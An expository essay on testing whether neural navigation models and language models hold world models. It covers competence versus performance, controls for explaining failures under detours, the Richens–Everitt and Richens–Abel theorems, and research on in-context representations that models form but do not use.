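Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished competence from performance. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning*, which credits the distinction to Noam Chomsky, describes competence as what someone can do under favourable conditions, and performance as what they do once extraneous factors interfere. In its example, someone whose view of a page is blocked can't read the page but hasn't lost the ability to read.

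*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* reports that the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. He argued that giving them a task in different ways can hide what either can do. The article also cites Hu and Frank, who showed that the extra demands of a test can mask a language model's abilities.

The distinction can also become an excuse, since anyone can attribute any failure to performance. To make the defence testable, its proponents have to name the interfering factor and predict that performance will recover without it. Beckmann and colleagues did this for the random-walk model by restoring its lost position. Their defence has real support, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the failures on the harshest detour test.

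Losing track of its position is "extraneous" to whether a model has learned the streets. But keeping track of position is part of navigating, so a model that loses its position lacks some of the competence to navigate.

### Six explanations and their controls

A collapse has at least six possible explanations, and each predicts a different result from some further test.

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
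|---|---|---|
| The model has no map | Edit its internal record of position | No edit makes it move as if it were elsewhere |
| It has a map but has lost its position | Restore the true position inside the model | Trips succeed again |
| It has a map and a position but can't plan from unusual states | Restore the position, then check every move | Moves stay legal, but the taxi doesn't arrive |
| The inputs are unfamiliar | Vary how improbable the disturbed routes are, with the number of forced turns fixed | Failures rise with improbability |
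| Nobody could have known of the change | Tell the model about it | Trips succeed again |
| Small errors compound over long trips | Run undisturbed trips of equal length and distance | They fail about as often |

More than one explanation may be right. In the random-walk model, unfamiliar trips seem to be what makes the model lose its position.

The simplest control is to compare matched trips, and published figures allow a rough version of this for the random-walk model. The model made an illegal move on 8.5% of undisturbed long trips and on 25.6% of trips in the harshest detour test. But the taxi had made at least 40 moves and still had at least 20 to go in only 15.0% of the states on the long trips, compared with 32.3% on the detour trips. If illegal moves rose in proportion to that share, we would expect them on about 18% of detour trips. Being far from the destination late in a trip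 might explain much of the gap. The comparison is imprecise, though, because the researchers sampled the model's turns on the long trips and used its top choice on the detour trips.

Small errors can matter even when they are rare. A model that makes one illegal move in every 300 will fail about 26% of 90-move trips, which is close to the failure rate in the detour test.

A dose-response curve, which shows how success changes as the tester forces more turns, can distinguish this slow accumulation of errors from a sudden breakdown. In the adversarial version with half of all turns forced, the random-walk model completed 93% of trips. Even a nine-move trip would contain four or five forced turns, so the model must have recovered from about 98% of them. The shortest-path model usually failed after one forced turn. Compounding errors can't explain such an abrupt failure, but it could happen if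 the model had no map, lost track of its position or received an unfamiliar input.

The tester can also control for a lost position without access to the model's activations, by starting a new trip after the forced turn from the taxi's current intersection to the same destination. The shortest-path model completes 99% of ordinary trips, and Beckmann and colleagues found that it stays on real streets in 72% of trips between points drawn from the whole map, so it would probably complete most of the restarted trips. Completing them would show that the history before the restart had caused the failure. It wouldn't show that the model had a map, because the route memoriser in the nine-intersection city would also pass, by looking up E, N when given "5 3" as a new trip.

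Telling the model about a change works best when a separate test confirms that it interprets the message correctly. If it passes that test but still fails in the changed environment, missing information about the change didn't cause the failure.

A successful edit to the model's internal state is good evidence that the model uses the edited information, but a failed edit may only mean that the researchers looked for the information in the wrong form. The absence of a map is therefore the hardest of the six explanations to establish directly. It gains support mainly when several ways of finding and using a map have failed and the other explanations don't fit.

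### Deciding whether to use the model

Whatever the cause, a collapse shows that the system is unreliable under the change that was tested. Someone deciding whether to deploy it may need to know nothing more. Suppose a company wants to use the shortest-path model for directions, and its drivers miss a turn on one trip in five. If the model fails 1% of undisturbed trips and 96% of the others, the overall failure rate is

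0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 96% = 20%

If the company can tolerate a failure rate of at most 5%, it should reject the model even if the model's activations contain a perfect map.

*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, makes a similar argument about much higher stakes. It argues against entrusting global infrastructure to a system that can't do arithmetic or solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Its examples concern older models, such as o3. The argument doesn't rely on any claim about world models, but it does require the test to be relevant to the job. Failing a puzzle is weaker evidence that a system can't run a power grid than failing a simulation of the grid would be.

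Knowing why the model fails helps the company repair the system and predict which untested changes will be dangerous. If the model fails because of the trip's history, software could restart it from the taxi's current position after every missed turn. If the restarted trips failed between 1% and 28% of the time, the overall failure rate would fall from 20% to between 1% and about 6%. If the map itself is wrong, restarting won't correct it, and the model needs better training.

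### What survival would prove

Surviving one kind of perturbation shows that a model is reliable under that kind, at the strengths tested. To infer that it has a world model, a tester has to rule out simpler ways of passing. For forced turns in a small city, a large table of histories would be enough to pass, but such a table would be impractical for Manhattan.

Two theorems from Google DeepMind describe conditions under which survival really does require a world model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment where some variables cause others. A causal model of this environment specifies which variables directly affect each one (its "parents") and with what probabilities:

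P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

It also gives the correct probabilities when someone intervenes, for instance by forcing one variable to take a particular value. The agent's regret, δ, is how much worse it does on average than the best possible policy:

δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

U is the utility, a score for how well things turn out. By the theorem, if an agent has low regret under a large enough set of interventions, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model. The error in each probability goes to zero as δ does, and is proportional to δ when δ is small.

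The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a driver has to choose between a tunnel, which always takes 30 minutes, and a bridge, which takes 20 minutes when clear and 50 when jammed. Rain jams the bridge with an unknown probability j. The tester announces that with probability q it will rain, and that otherwise the police will keep the bridge clear. The expected time by bridge is then

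20 + 30qj minutes

A perfect driver switches to the tunnel when this reaches 30, at qj = 1/3. If the driver switches at q = 0.5, the tester can conclude that j is 2/3, even though the driver never stated a belief about rain. If the driver's choices might be up to a minute worse than the best, j must lie between 0.60 and 0.73. More questions of this kind reveal the other probabilities and the direction of each causal link.

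Richens and Everitt also prove a result in the other direction. Anyone who has an approximate causal model can calculate policies with low regret.

### Why the detour test falls short of the theorem

The theorem requires the agent to have low regret under interventions on every variable that affects the outcome, and under random mixtures of those interventions. It assumes that the right choice depends on the state of the environment, and it allows for rare exceptions in which causes happen to cancel out. The agent may be told which intervention has taken place. This makes the task easier, so the conclusion also holds for agents that adapt without being told.

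Richens and Everitt explicitly exclude interventions that override the agent's own decisions, as forced turns do. Closures fit better because they change the environment. But the 12 streets of the nine-intersection city can be open or closed in 4,096 combinations, and closing one street at a time tests only 12 of them. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to a smaller set of changes would still have some causal knowledge, though less complete.

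The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. In the bridge example, the driver's choice changes neither the weather nor the traffic. But a taxi's turn changes where the taxi is, so the theorem as proved doesn't cover navigation. Richens and Everitt think the theorem could be extended, because this assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

### New goals in an unchanged world

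The second theorem does allow actions to change the state. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals instead. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as going to one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The theorem applies to an agent if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

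From such an agent's choices, one can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101. An agent that can pursue longer sequences must therefore contain a more accurate model.

The method again relies on choices between alternatives. Imagine that the street north of intersection 5 crosses a drawbridge, which is down with an unknown probability P. The agent will attempt the crossing 100 times, and its first action commits it to the goal of getting across either at most k times or more than k times. A good agent picks the more likely goal, so its choice will switch when k is close to 100P.

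The theorem assumes a finite environment whose rules stay the same and in which every state is reachable from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state, whereas the taxi models must infer their position from past turns. The detour test sets only one sub-goal, reaching the destination, and with a single sub-goal the theorem gives no useful limit on the error.

In an ordinary street network, every transition probability P is 0 or 1, so the formula gives an error of zero, and an agent that met the conditions would have to encode the whole map exactly. But the conditions are just as strict. Without chance, a fixed policy either always achieves a goal or always fails it, so a single failure on an achievable goal would disqualify the agent.

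Richens and colleagues show separately that even a perfect agent reveals nothing about the probabilities if it cares only about the very next step. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

Neither theorem supports the argument from collapse. They show that broad success requires a model, which doesn't imply that a model guarantees success. The result that a causal model is enough to calculate a good policy doesn't establish that guarantee either, because an agent could have the model and never do the calculation, or do it badly.

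In the 2025 paper, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every level of training and every sequence length tested, the agents failed some goals completely. Yet the researchers could still recover the environment's probabilities with a low average error, so the agents' model was largely accurate despite these failures. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

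Together, the two theorems also imply that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. An agent might know exactly how accidents and traffic jams will develop after each of its actions, and so be able to plan for any goal, without knowing whether accidents cause jams or jams cause accidents. It would need to know this to predict what happens when the police prevent accidents.

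### Having a map and using it

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that the term "world model" has no precise definition, which explains some of the disagreement about the taxi models. The survey *World Models* (2026) requires a world model to include only enough for useful prediction and control, not a complete copy of the world. By that standard, the random-walk model could have a world model despite its mistakes, but by the definition Vafa and colleagues use, it does not.

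Li and colleagues set several conditions that separate having a representation of the world's state from using it.

They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could compute the same state directly from the input. In the nine-intersection city, the taxi's column is its starting column plus the number of E moves minus the number of W moves, and its row follows in the same way. A linear probe could work out the position from the raw input, so finding it in a network's activations would not show that the network had learned a world model. Manhattan is less regular, and a probe on an untrained transformer seldom found the right intersection there.

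A world model is "emergent" if the state can't be read as simply from the network's output as from its internals. The taxi models probably meet this condition, since many intersections have the same exits, so a list of likely next moves doesn't identify the place. A world model is "causal" if the represented state determines some aspect of what the network does. The edits to the random-walk model's position were designed to test this.

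Richens and colleagues object that editing tests of this kind risk circular reasoning. They argue that expecting an agent to behave sensibly after someone edits its world model already assumes that the agent has a causal world model. The objection is reasonable if researchers take the sensible behaviour for granted, but Beckmann and colleagues measured it. Their edits could have failed, and usually did when they inserted a random position.

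A world model can also be "local", meaning that it works only for part of the world or in some contexts. Li and colleagues suspect that this is the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system. The description fits the random-walk model, which uses its map well on ordinary trips but less reliably when it is late in a trip and far from its destination. Li and colleagues add that a network may combine a world model with unrelated rules of thumb, in which case the world model explains only part of the network's behaviour.

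Language models can also form a map and then fail to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation "inert" in a given context if researchers can read it but it plays no causal role in the response, and "deployable" if it does play a causal role.

Researchers arranged unrelated words on a grid or along a line and showed models a long list produced by moving between neighbouring words. In four open-weight models, the internal representations of the words gradually came to reflect the layout. The models could usually continue the list correctly when they had to do so immediately. When a few formatting tokens separated the list from the answer, they did much worse, although their representations of the layout were just as good.

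In a second task, the models received the list and several examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the word two places below it on the grid, and had to apply the rule to a new word. On a 4-by-4 grid, accuracy reached only about 40% for rules of one or two steps. For the one-step rule, choosing at random among the neighbours that appear in the list would score 33%.

Lepori and colleagues then gave the models the coordinates of every word in plain text. Some of the open-weight models now scored above 75%, so difficulty in learning the rule couldn't explain all of the earlier failures. The layout was also less clear in the models' representations of the words in the examples than in the list. The models had formed the map while reading the list, but apparently only part of it carried over to the examples.

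Lepori and colleagues ran the same task on four reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. With the coordinates written out, the two Gemini models scored almost perfectly. The researchers couldn't inspect these models' activations, so they asked the Gemini models to describe the layout. The models often but not always recognised a grid of the right size, and an answer counted as correct even if it put the words in the wrong places. These models' failures could therefore come from an incomplete map or from not using a complete one.
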